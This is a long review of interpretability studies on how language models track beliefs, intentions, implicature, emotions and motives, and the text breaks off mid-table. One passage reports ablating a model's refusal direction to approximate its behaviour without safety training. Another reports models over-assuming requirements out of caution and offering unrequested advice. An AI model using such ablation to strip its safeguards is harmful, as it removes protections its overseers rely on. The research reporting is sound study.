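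Researchers have looked for brain regions specialised for theory of mind by comparing stories about beliefs with stories about photographs. In an example from *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, Julia sees an ice cream van heading for the lake but does not see it turn off to the town hall. In the matching story, she photographs the van by a pond before it moves to the market place. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a meta-analysis, found 15 studies that made this kind of comparison. *Functional Neuroimaging of Theory of Mind* (Koster-Hale and Saxe, 2013) presents the average result for 63 people. Its regions of interest include the right temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. Researchers call such a contrast a localizer, and some have since applied the idea to language models.

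Researchers still dispute whether the region deals only with minds. The same area, or one near it, also becomes active when people redirect their attention, and Mitchell's *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* argues against a specialised role.

*Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007) compared how 11 patients reasoned about false beliefs and false photographs. In the photograph task, a woman photographs the inside of two boxes, a man swaps the boxes, and the patient then sees the photo and has to choose the box that holds the object. Because the photo is used as a clue to where the object is now, it can be false in the same sense as a belief. Four patients passed both this task and a matching false-belief task, and seven failed both. Three of the seven did well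 on control tasks for memory and for resisting an obvious wrong answer, so general difficulties of that kind do not easily explain their failures. Even in people, then, reasoning about beliefs may share machinery with reasoning about photographs. However, the sample is small, and a single patient who failed only one of the tasks would weaken the case.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues brought the photograph comparison to language models and added a version in Python code, with no people or scenes at all. In each task, something records a fact, the fact changes, and the question is about the record:

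| Task | Outdated record | Up-to-date record | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice watches Bob move the truck | Where would Alice go to find it? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before Bob moves the truck | The photographer takes it afterwards | Where does the photograph show it? |
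| Code | `b = a.copy()`, and then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, and then an item in `a` changes | What is that item in `b`? |

In Python, `a.copy()` creates a separate list, which doesn't change when `a` does. Writing `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too. Sahin and colleagues call the mismatch between a record and the present state "divergence".

Their main model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads. They patched one head's output at a time from the last token of one prompt into the last token of another, and measured how the model's preference changed. They used three types of prompt pairs. In divergence pairs, only one record is outdated, but the right answer is the same. In answer pairs, the right answer changes but the record's status does not. In combined pairs, both change.

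Swapping the streets in the food truck stories gives a divergence pair. In one story, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. In the other, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. She will go to Elm Avenue in both. If a head carries only the answer "Elm Avenue", copying it from the first story to the second should make no difference. If it carries "her information is out of date", copying it should push the second answer towards Juniper Lane, where the truck used to be, even though that answer is wrong in both stories.

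The causal mediation score measures this push:

s = [f(p\*, y′) − f(p\*, y)] − [f(p, y′) − f(p, y)]

Here p is the second prompt and p\* is the same prompt with the head's output replaced. The right answer is y, and y′ is the answer that the patch should favour if the hypothesis is correct. The function f gives an answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. One extra logit multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Juniper" is 6 logits behind "Elm" before the patch and 2 behind after it. Then s = −2 − (−6) = 4. The model still answers "Elm", but the patch has moved it towards "Juniper".

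### Deciding which record to use, then reading it

Heads with large effects on the divergence pairs were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those with large effects on the answer pairs were mostly in layers 36 to 46. For each type of pair, Sahin and colleagues averaged each head's scores over many prompts to get a profile with one number per head. The divergence and answer profiles were only weakly correlated (0.21). But their sum had a correlation of 0.98 with the profile for the combined pairs, compared with 0.81 for the divergence profile alone and 0.72 for the answer profile alone.

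To check whether the match arose only because heads in the same layer have similar effects, Sahin and colleagues set negative scores to zero and shuffled the heads within each layer. The correlation fell from 0.97 to at most 0.45, so the match depends on individual heads. Qwen seems to first determine whether to use the old or the current state and then retrieve the answer, with largely separate heads for each step.

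Gemma-2-27B showed the same order of layers, and the sum again matched the combined profile, with a correlation of 0.99. Sahin and colleagues tested Gemma on the belief and photograph stories but did not repeat the steering experiments.

The divergence profiles in Qwen were similar across tasks, with correlations of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.87 between beliefs and code. Memorising stories about people who leave a room would not easily explain this similarity alone, since the Python prompts contain no people or rooms. A very abstract template could still cover all three tasks, because in each one a record forms, something changes and a question follows.

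### Can a Python signal change an answer about Alice?

The same head could carry different information in different tasks, so Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the signal itself transfers. They took 22 heads that mattered for divergence in the belief stories and, for each task, calculated the average difference between a head's outputs for up-to-date and outdated records. They then steered the heads with these differences:

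z′ = z + α · s · ‖d_target‖ · d_source / ‖d_source‖

The vector z is a head's normal output, d_source is the average difference in the task that supplies the direction, and d_target is the difference in the task the question comes from. The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the change takes its direction from d_source and its size from d_target. The sign s is 1 or −1, whichever makes the record look more like the opposite kind, and α sets the strength.

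On belief questions, directions from photographs moved the model by 23.2 logits towards the other location, directions from beliefs by 20.9 and directions from code by 15.6. All three figures are relative to random directions of the same length. Reversing the sign reversed the effect, and assigning the directions to the wrong heads nearly eliminated it. The next table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own directions:

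| Questions about | Belief directions (%) | Photograph directions (%) | Code directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

A direction from Python code thus had three quarters as much effect on questions about Alice as a belief direction did. Transfer to photographs and code was weaker. The tasks seem to share part of the signal, but at least photographs and code also have some signal of their own. The percentages may slightly understate the shared part, because Sahin and colleagues fitted and tested each task's own directions on the same prompts.

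A large shift in logits does not always change the answer. In another experiment, they steered the residual stream just before 26 of the answer heads. In false-belief stories, these heads normally put 11.5% of their attention on the old location and 3.5% on the current one. Steering reversed this pattern and moved the model 13.5 logits towards the wrong answer, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. In true-belief stories, the opposite change lowered accuracy from 93% to 64%, while steering in a random direction lowered it to 86%.

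To measure how much of the effect came from redirecting these heads, the researchers restored the heads' original queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. This undid 21% of the shift in false-belief stories and 58% in true-belief stories. The divergence signal therefore seems to work partly by changing where later heads attend, but it also affects the answer in other ways.

### What the shared signal might mean

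As with BigToM, the signal in these stories could just mark what was mentioned first. To check, Sahin and colleagues wrote pairs of programs with the answer in the same position. The heads still had 89 to 99% of their usual effect.

Another test used programs that copied a list and then changed only some of its items, so the original and the copy still agreed on the rest. The outputs of the divergence heads reflected whether the list was a copy, but not detectably whether the item in question had changed. So "outdated" may be too specific a description, and the signal may mean that the record is separate from the original and no longer receives updates. In Noor's case, it would then mark that she had missed something, even when the question was about a fact that had not changed. In this test, the outputs also correlated with the item's position, so their meaning is not settled.

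Sahin and colleagues cite evidence that activity in the right temporo-parietal junction reflects what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true. Qwen's divergence heads do almost the opposite, carrying the status of the record while later heads carry its content. Although the divergence heads are general, the model could still represent the content of beliefs in a more specialised way elsewhere.

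### Why circuits specific to beliefs remain possible

Sahin and colleagues conclude that general machinery explains an important part of how the models solve these tasks, but they do not rule out belief-specific circuits. They searched for heads whose output at the last token affects the answer. By then, the model may already have inferred from "drives past the food truck" that Alice cannot see it being moved. Photographs and lists do not require this inference, so a circuit specific to minds might make it at earlier tokens.

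The stories were also very simple. They came from three templates, each with two possible answers and one person whose belief mattered. With only one such person, a general preference for the old location would be hard to distinguish from a pointer to that person's record. If Alice and Bob held different beliefs, the model would also have to track whose record is whose. Sahin and colleagues did not test such stories, or whether the same heads matter for desires, intentions or beliefs about beliefs.

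They also did not test false signs, such as the label on Noor's pitcher, which would match beliefs more closely than photographs and copied lists do.

### A few parameters with widespread effects

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for theory of mind in a model's parameters instead of its activations. They estimated how much each parameter matters for theory-of-mind questions from the average squared slope of the loss:

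sensitivity of θⱼ = (1 / n) · Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ / ∂θⱼ)²

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on question i, and θⱼ is one parameter. If a small change to θⱼ would greatly affect the loss, its sensitivity is high. Wu and colleagues took the most sensitive parameters, left out those that were also important for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the rest with the average value in the same matrix. They changed at most 0.005% of the parameters in a matrix. Random changes of this kind had no significant effect, but the targeted ones lowered the average theory-of-mind score of most models:

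| Model | Average score before (%) | After (%) | One false-belief task before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7 | 49.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.8 | 51.7 | 87.5 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 43.4 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3 | 38.1 | 18.5 | 54.5 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8 | 63.4 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

The false-belief task in the last two columns involves a container with a misleading label, like Sam's bag of popcorn. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved on this task, but its score fell from 41% to 17% on a version where the character can see the contents. It may simply have begun to follow the label more often. That would be another change in a default answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved much more on false beliefs, while its average hardly changed. The results overstate the typical damage because Wu and colleagues tried 25 cut-offs for each model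 and reported the one that lowered its theory-of-mind score the most.

Besides damaging theory of mind, changing the sensitive parameters made most of the models worse at repeating a passage of text and at MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced this to positional encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens. Many models rotate each token's vectors according to its position before attention heads compare them, so a match depends on how far apart two tokens are. The sensitive parameters affected the parts of these vectors with the largest values. Changing these parameters also disrupted the models' usual placement of spare attention on the first token, so some attention went to the wrong words.

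The change did not harm Jamba, which does not use this method, but one model is little evidence about a whole class. The damage to the other models suggests that answering theory-of-mind questions depends on finding the right words in a story, as lookbacks do. It does not show that the altered parameters are specific to reasoning about minds. A better test would select parameters in the same way for photograph stories, then compare how altering each set affects both tasks.

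### Understanding minds and claiming to have one

Theory of mind covers one's own mental states as well as other people's, so a model that says it is conscious might be using the same machinery it uses to reason about Noor. If so, training it not to make such claims could harm its understanding of other people. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and two versions of Gemma-2.

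Developers train such models to refuse unsafe requests. Kim and colleagues suppressed a direction in the residual stream associated with these refusals, to approximate how the models would behave without safety training. They then asked the models to rate their own mental qualities from 0 to 10. The ratings rose by 2.1 points for consciousness, 1.8 for sentience and 2.9 for agency. The models also attributed more mind to robots, animals and the ocean. Very few of the requests the researchers used to find the direction concerned whether an AI has a mind, so safety training seems to discourage such attributions as a side effect.

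Scores on theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly. They rose by 2.4 points on one test and 0.8 on another, and fell by 4.2 on a third. The fall was close to significant (p = 0.063), so a small loss remains possible. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that claims about having a mind and reasoning about characters' minds depend on the same machinery.

Kim and colleagues also compared directions inside Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning. In one late layer, the angle between the refusal direction and the direction for attributing minds to non-human things grew from 97° to 122°, making the two more opposed. The angle between the refusal direction and the theory-of-mind direction changed less, from 85° to 77°, and did not change significantly on average across layers. But the theory-of-mind direction was computed as the difference between right and wrong answers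 to questions about characters, so it may partly represent correctness.

These experiments separate the two abilities in only one direction. Showing the other direction would require an intervention that damages reasoning about characters but leaves the models' descriptions of themselves unchanged. The results suggest that asking a model whether it has a mind is a poor way to find out how well it understands other minds, but they don't show whether the models' claims about themselves are true.

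### Does general bookkeeping explain theory of mind away?

Suppose a model answers false-belief questions by tracking which records have missed an update. On one view, the model then has no real theory of mind. It only tracks old and new values, which happens to give the right answer in false-belief stories. The transfer from Python code supports this view, as does the gap that Gu and colleagues found in GPT-5 between judging what a character knows and predicting what the character will do. A system that only tracked values could show the same gap.

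Others could reply that theory of mind is partly made of such bookkeeping, just as accounting is partly made of addition, which has many other uses. The patients who failed both the belief and photograph tasks suggest that human reasoning about beliefs may also depend on general abilities. On this view, the process would count as theory of mind if it is connected to the model's other information about people, such as that Alice has no record of the truck's move because she did not see it, and that she will drive to Elm Avenue because she wants a taco.

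The disagreement is therefore more about how seeing, wanting and acting fit together than about whether the bookkeeping is general. For the models in these experiments, the evidence for bookkeeping is much stronger than the evidence for a general grasp of those connections. That favours the first view as an account of how the models pass simple false-belief tests. It does not show that they have no other understanding of minds, because the experiments hardly tested for any.

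A slightly longer story about Noor could help distinguish the two views. Suppose she watches her coworker replace the oat milk with almond milk, but the "oat milk" label stays on the pitcher. A customer then reads the label. Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk, while the customer believes it contains oat milk. If the customer hears Noor mention the almond milk, the customer's belief should change but the label should not. A model with only a signal for "outdated" could not determine which record the remark should update.

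## Can a speaker's intention or implied meaning be read from the activations?

Probes can identify what a person wants from a reply using a model's activations, even when the person's wording wasn't in the probe's training data. Some models still give replies that don't fit what the person wants. There is much less evidence on whether probes can identify implied meaning, because most studies of it test models' answers rather than their activations.

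Suppose a customer asks Noor, "Can you make that with oat milk?" A probe could look for four different things:

| Target of the probe | Example |
|---|---|
| A character's belief | Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk |
| A user's trait | The person chatting with the model is a vegan |
| A speaker's intention | The customer wants Noor to make the drink |
| Implied content | "Please make it with oat milk" |

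A speaker's intention often matches what they imply, but a liar's intention to deceive is not part of what the lie conveys. Intentions can also change from one message to the next, unlike traits, which usually stay the same.

### Praise or criticism?

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) looks for the goal of the person writing to the model. Kwon notes that earlier probes have read users' attributes and story characters' beliefs. The people in this study share something they have made, which some want recognised as an achievement and others want evaluated.

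Messages from someone who wants recognition and someone who wants an evaluation end the same way, for example with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," and differ only in the sentence before that. Someone who wants recognition might write, "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." Someone who wants an evaluation might start with "Be blunt". The messages draw on 60 objects and eight wordings of each wish. Kwon ran 120 messages through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, recorded the activations just before the reply, and trained a linear probe on up to 40 directions in which the activations varied most.

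Because the endings are identical, the probe cannot read the wish from the last words themselves. Attention can still carry a surface cue such as "blunt" forward to the final token, so holding out wordings is a better safeguard. The probe trained on seven pairs of wordings and then classified messages that used the eighth. It scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24, while a bag-of-words baseline tested the same way scored 0.48, about the same as guessing. In a deliberately flawed version that did not hold out the test wordings, the probe scored 1.00 even at layer 6.

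The probe reached 1.00 on all six models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. But "Be blunt" is a command and "I'm proud of this one" is not, so the probe might have detected only that someone was making a request. Kwon therefore added messages that ask for recognition outright, such as "please just celebrate this with me". With these messages added, the probe's best scores on four models were 0.96 to 1.00, compared with 0.69 for bag-of-words.

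The bag-of-words baseline is weak, though, because it cannot connect "blunt" in one wording with "honest" in another, as any system that represents word meanings can. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probed for what a user's query requires, included a stronger baseline, a classifier on sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model that summarise a sentence's meaning). When the wording was misleading, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B got every part of the prediction right for 60% of queries, against 37% for the embedding classifier. A similar baseline might do well on Kwon's messages, because they state the wish. The perfect scores may therefore show little more than that the models represent a stated preference.

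### When the sender leaves the wish unstated

In a harder version, the sender gives only a context and doesn't state the wish. "It's a birthday present for my mom" is meant to suggest that they want appreciation, and "it's going in my portfolio" that they want scrutiny. Probes scored 0.87 to 0.95 on the six models and 0.93 on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Bag-of-words scored 0.65, so the wish was easier to predict from the words alone than before.

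A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio. To separate warmth from intention, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each wish. A probe trained on the warm messages scored 0.83 on the neutral ones in Qwen-3B but only 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing gives 0.50. Training on the neutral messages and testing on the warm ones gave 0.75 and 0.80. The probes therefore detect something besides warmth, but what they detect depends partly on the context. Kwon also points out that the directions for intention and warmth are nearly perpendicular. This is weak evidence that the two are distinct, because most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

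The labels may also be wrong, because Kwon fixed them when writing the messages and did not ask other readers what each sender wanted. Someone making a present for their mother may well want to hear about its flaws before wrapping it. If so, the probe might be distinguishing private occasions from professional ones. It could also be picking up user traits, since "I don't usually share what I make" suggests a beginner.

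A second contrast was between people who want support with a difficulty and people who want help solving it. Probes scored lower on this contrast, at 0.71 to 0.86, but word choice explains less of the result, since a bag-of-words classifier reached only 0.57.

### Does the model act on what it represents?

Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it acknowledged the object without offering feedback or help. A word list did the scoring, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters, one of them Kwon, on 88% of a sample of 60 replies. The table shows how often each model honoured the wish, with and without steering:

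| Model | Unsteered (%) | Steered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

The first three models often gave advice that nobody had asked for, although a probe could read the wish perfectly from their activations. The other three usually followed the wish without help. Size does not fully explain the difference, since Mistral-7B did better than Qwen2.5-14B, and Qwen2.5-32B scored only 78%. Kwon preregistered a test of whether the models that did better align the intention more closely with the opening words of an acknowledgement, but the result was inconclusive.

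Kwon steered by adding the probe's weight vector to the residual stream at the last token. In Qwen-3B, this worked at layer 30 when the added vector was as long as the average activation there. A vector 1.5 times as long made the replies incoherent. An explicit instruction in the prompt worked about as well as steering, raising the rate to 93%. A vague hint to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

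An earlier attempt had failed. It used the difference between the average activations for the two wishes, at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate. Kwon then changed both the kind of vector and the layer, so it isn't clear which change mattered. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) suggests it was the layer, because steering for truthfulness and sentiment consistently worked better with directions closer to the difference in averages than with the direction that made the best probe.

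Searching for the best layer can also inflate a result. Kwon checked for this in two models by choosing the layer on half the objects and testing on the other half. Steering still raised the rate from 70% to 100% in Qwen-3B and from 53% to 87% in Llama. For the other four models, the search and the test used the same messages.

### One vector for everyone

Even without steering, the person's wish influenced the models' replies, though not enough. The two smaller Qwen models offered feedback to 35% and 40% of the people who wanted recognition, compared with 77% and 80% of those who asked for an evaluation.

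Kwon also applied the recognition vector to people who had asked for criticism. Averaging the rates for the two smaller Qwen models gives the following comparison:

| | Honours a wish for recognition (%) | Honours a wish for evaluation (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen models, unsteered | 62.5 | 78.5 | 70.5 |
| Smaller Qwen models, steered | 96.5 | 9.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 57 | 68 | 62.5 |
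| Llama-3.1-8B, steered | 85 | 42 | 63.5 |

Steering made the Qwen models worse overall at giving people what they wanted, and did not improve Llama. Much of the gain came from a change in the default response, as with DeepSeek's answers about beliefs. Kwon argues that the vector imposes an intention rather than merely suppressing feedback, because it is nearly perpendicular to a direction fitted to the feedback. Even if that is right, imposing the same intention on every message does not help a model respond to what each person actually wants.

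The evidence that this particular direction matters is also modest. In Qwen-3B, steering towards evaluation produced feedback in 17 of 24 replies, while steering towards recognition did so in 3, a difference of 14. Among 48 random directions, the largest difference was 13. With longer replies, the learned direction's difference fell to 4, while random directions produced differences of up to 12. For the contrast between support and help, random directions worked as well as the learned one even in the initial test.

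In Qwen-3B, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering became effective only at layer 28. Kwon interprets this as the model representing the wish before using it, but acknowledges that the same order is common for information that models do use. Kwon ran the study alone, using templated messages and 23 more natural ones that Kwon also wrote. The study provides good evidence that models represent at least one kind of intention, but weaker evidence about why they fail to act on it.

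### Drive to the car wash

The same kind of gap appears when a question has an unstated requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models recommend walking and overlook that the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, wrote four versions of each of 100 such scenarios. One leaves the requirement implicit, one states it, one adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and one changes the scenario so that the requirement no longer applies.

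Linear probes tested on scenarios outside their training set distinguished the first two versions with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then patched in the final token's activations from the version that states the requirement. In Qwen, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600, but had little effect when the requirement did not apply. In GPT-OSS, it had almost no effect in either case.

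Li et al. conclude that GPT-OSS represents the requirement but does not use it. The failed patch is consistent with this explanation, but it might also have failed because the model makes its decision at other tokens or layers. The probe may also have detected some of the wording that removed the requirement.

A model can also answer these questions correctly out of caution, by assuming that a requirement applies. Seven of 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, showed this bias, doing noticeably better when the requirement applied than when it didn't. Asking models to reason step by step or list the preconditions made the bias much stronger and barely improved their answers when the requirement applied.

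### Does "some" mean "not all"?

In *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, Cho and Kim (2024) tested whether two early models, BERT and GPT-2, represent "some" as meaning "not all". They took 198 sentences from the British National Corpus and wrote two interpretations of each. For "Some information should be secret", the literal interpretation begins with "Possibly all" and the implied one with "Not all".

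They turned each sentence into a vector from the model's last layer and measured the angle between vectors with cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The original sentence was closer to the "not all" version in 170 of 198 cases for BERT and 145 for GPT-2.

These counts do not show that either model draws the implicature. Cosine similarity reflects everything a vector encodes, including grammar, style and how common a phrase is. "Some" and "not all" are ordinary ways to start a sentence, while "possibly all" is unusual. A useful control would replace "some" with "at least some", which doesn't suggest "not all" as strongly. If the preference for "not all" stayed the same, it would have little to do with the implicature.

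Cho and Kim also take similarities above 0.5 as a sign that the sentences are close in meaning, but their method would give even opposite vectors a similarity of 0.5. They rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1 and then applied σ, the function that probes use to turn a score into a probability. On that range, σ only gives values between 0.50 and 0.73. These steps do not affect which interpretation is closer.

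Their second experiment put a question before the sentence. After "Should all information be secret?", the answer "Some information should be secret" strongly suggests "not all". After "Should any information be secret?", it does so much less. People take more effort to interpret "some" after a question with "all". Cho and Kim looked for something similar in the models' surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(sentence | context)

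A less expected sentence has a higher surprisal. GPT-2's median was 6.33 bits after "all" and 6.09 after "any", a small but statistically significant difference. BERT's medians were 0.00045 and 0.00041. Cho and Kim conclude from these that context does not affect BERT's interpretation, but BERT gave the answer a probability of over 99.9% in both cases, which left almost no room for a difference. The GPT-2 medians are also a problem because they measure the surprisal of the token after the answer, not the answer itself.

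A more direct approach would be to train a probe to detect "not all" in sentences that state it, then apply it to sentences with "some". The probe should respond less when the speaker adds "in fact, all of them". *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a related plan to probe for several pragmatic features in Japanese and English and steer the model along the directions found. If a probe reads a feature well but steering along its direction has little effect on the model's choices, the probe has probably learned a quirk of the data.

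### Are models following meaning or position?

Earlier researchers tested implied meaning through natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a test with about 25,500 sentence pairs. The paper describes this as probing, but it examines the models' answers, not their activations.

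The pairs cover implicatures and presuppositions. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted. "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat, and so do "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and "Did Jo's cat yawn?" An implicature behaves differently, because a speaker can cancel it:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Literal relation | Relation with the implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo ate some of the cake | Jo did not eat all of it | Neither | Follows |
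| Jo ate some of the cake | Jo ate all of it | Neither | Contradicts |
| Jo ate all of the cake | Jo ate some of it | Follows | Contradicts |

BERT had been trained on a general inference dataset in which examples of presupposition and implicature were rare. In a sample of 200 pairs, at least two of three experts agreed on only eight presuppositions and three implicatures. Even so, BERT reliably inferred "not all" from "some", and it recognised certain presuppositions, such as those of "only", even in negated sentences. But it failed on "or", which also carries an implicature, treating it as a synonym of "and".

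These sentences come from templates, and *PROPRES* (2023) points out that the test had no human scores for comparison. *NOPE* (Parrish, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) used naturally occurring sentences and collected people's judgements. Models handled the simple cases but missed the less common ones where context changes what people infer.

A model can answer a question about a presupposition correctly by using a shortcut. In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife". People conclude that Theo has a wife, although some theories predict only that he has one if he hates sonnets. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two models related to BERT, agreed with people on all 900 original pairs of sentence and conclusion. But "follows" was the correct answer every time, so a model that always gave it would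 also have scored 100%.

The researchers then changed the sentences so that the conclusion no longer followed. For example, "She'll never watch *Titanic* again" does not imply that Nadia has watched *Star Wars*. After further training on similar material, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and two models with one billion parameters all scored below 4% on the changed sentences containing "again". They still classified the conclusion as implied, apparently because "again" remained in the expected position.

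To see which words mattered, Azin and colleagues used integrated gradients:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

This moves gradually from a neutral input x′ to the real input x and adds up how strongly word i affects the model's output F along the way. On one set of sentences where both models scored at least 99%, the words that create the presupposition had 11 to 17 times the average influence in RoBERTa but below-average influence in DeBERTa. Models with similar accuracy can therefore reach their answers in different ways. Changing the meaning of those words did not significantly change their influence in any of the four models.

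The models in this study are small, and a single linguist checked the labels of the altered sentences. Tests of somewhat larger models also give reasons for caution. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026), the models whose ratings were closest to people's often gave reasoning that failed criteria from pragmatic theory. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that models often accept false presuppositions. For example, when asked when Noor stopped serving almond milk, a model may give a date even if she never served it.

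### Irony, politeness and indirect requests

Research on irony has mostly tested models' answers, and published probes for it are hard to find. The closest work concerns rhetorical questions, such as "Who would ever agree with this?" In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B with 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit.

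The accuracy measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen rhetorical question a higher score than a genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. Trained probes reached about 0.8 to 0.9 on questions from the source they were trained on and 0.7 to 0.8 on questions from the other source. The directions learned from the two sources were quite different, with cosine similarities of about 0.2 to 0.4, so the probes' success across sources may not mean that they found one general direction for rhetorical questions.

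The probes also disagreed about which questions were most rhetorical. Yao and colleagues compared the top 20% under each probe using the Jaccard index, the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index was often below 0.2. Two groups with an index of 0.2 share a third of their members, while random groups of this size would share a fifth. Questions that organise a long argument tended to score high on the Reddit direction, while short remarks and jokes tended to score high on the Twitter direction. The second-highest example for the Twitter direction was a genuine request for information. A probe that works on new data may therefore rely on several loosely related cues, and calling its direction "rhetorical intent" would be misleading.

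A probe for irony would need an even more careful design. For the satnav remark, researchers would have to keep the sentence and the delay the same and vary only whether the speaker is being ironic or lying.

Politeness appears in this literature mainly as a test for steering methods. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) steers models between polite and impolite text and describes the task as scarcely explored. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also builds a politeness direction from the difference between average activations. Such steering changes the style of a model's own text but does not show whether the model represents a speaker's reason for being polite, such as respect, caution or sarcasm.

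Work on indirect requests is equally limited. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) tests models' answers and finds that understanding indirect speech acts goes together with understanding implicatures that depend on relevance. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as asking, promising or apologising. *Latent-IM* (2026) comes closer to a probe for speech acts. It recovers the state of a conversation from a model's residual stream and describes what to do next in terms of general conversational moves. That could help a voice assistant decide when to ask for clarification, but it is different from detecting that the customer's question to Noor is a request.

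### Emotions that people feel

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used 6,800 short descriptions of events. The people who wrote the descriptions had also chosen one of 13 emotions and rated how they saw the event, for example how pleasant it was and who caused it. Psychologists call such evaluations appraisals.

In ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, probes for emotion reached nearly their full accuracy by the middle layers. Patching the last token's activations from one description into another also began to transfer the emotion at the middle layers. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, patching attention outputs worked at layers 9 to 11, where attention shifted to the emotionally important words.

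However, the researchers kept only the descriptions for which the model's answer matched the writer's, so the emotion the person felt was always also the word the model was about to produce. The probes could have detected that word rather than the person's emotion, and the patches could have transferred it. A better test would include descriptions that the model gets wrong, as with false beliefs.

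The experiments on appraisals avoid part of this problem because the model is not asked about them. Tak and colleagues trained a probe for each appraisal, giving a vector vₐ, and removed the part that the other appraisals share:

zₐ = (I − P₋ₐ) vₐ

Here, I is the identity matrix, and P₋ₐ keeps only the part of a vector that can be built from the other appraisal vectors. Adding zₐ at layer 9 of Llama-3.2-1B changed the answers much as psychological theory predicts. Strengthening the sense that someone else was responsible led to more anger, and weakening it led to more guilt. Increasing pleasantness led to more joy and pride.

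This suggests that the model connects emotions with their usual causes. But the researchers did not remove the directions for the emotions themselves, so the vector for pleasantness may just have pushed the model towards the word "joy". They also acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions in the model. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) summarises other studies that locate emotion concepts in layers, neurons and attention heads. In some of those studies, researchers could change the emotion a text expressed without changing its topic.

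### Motives behind an action

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares the motives a probe detects with those a model reports. In the paper's story, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services that nobody provided, and either stays silent or reports it. Gemma 4 12B rated how much Bauer was motivated by duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm the colleague. When Bauer reported the fraud, the model rated concern higher, and self-interest and malice lower, than people did. Four Claude models showed the same pattern.

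Wu and Shi trained the probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions with different motives. They then put the probe's reading and the model's rating, both taken from the same token, on a common scale. On this scale, 1 is the average for texts that state the motive, and 0 is the average for texts that state an opposing one, such as self-interest when the motive is concern for others.

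| Motive | Reported within the clinic: probe | Reported within the clinic: rating | Reported to the authorities: probe | Reported to the authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
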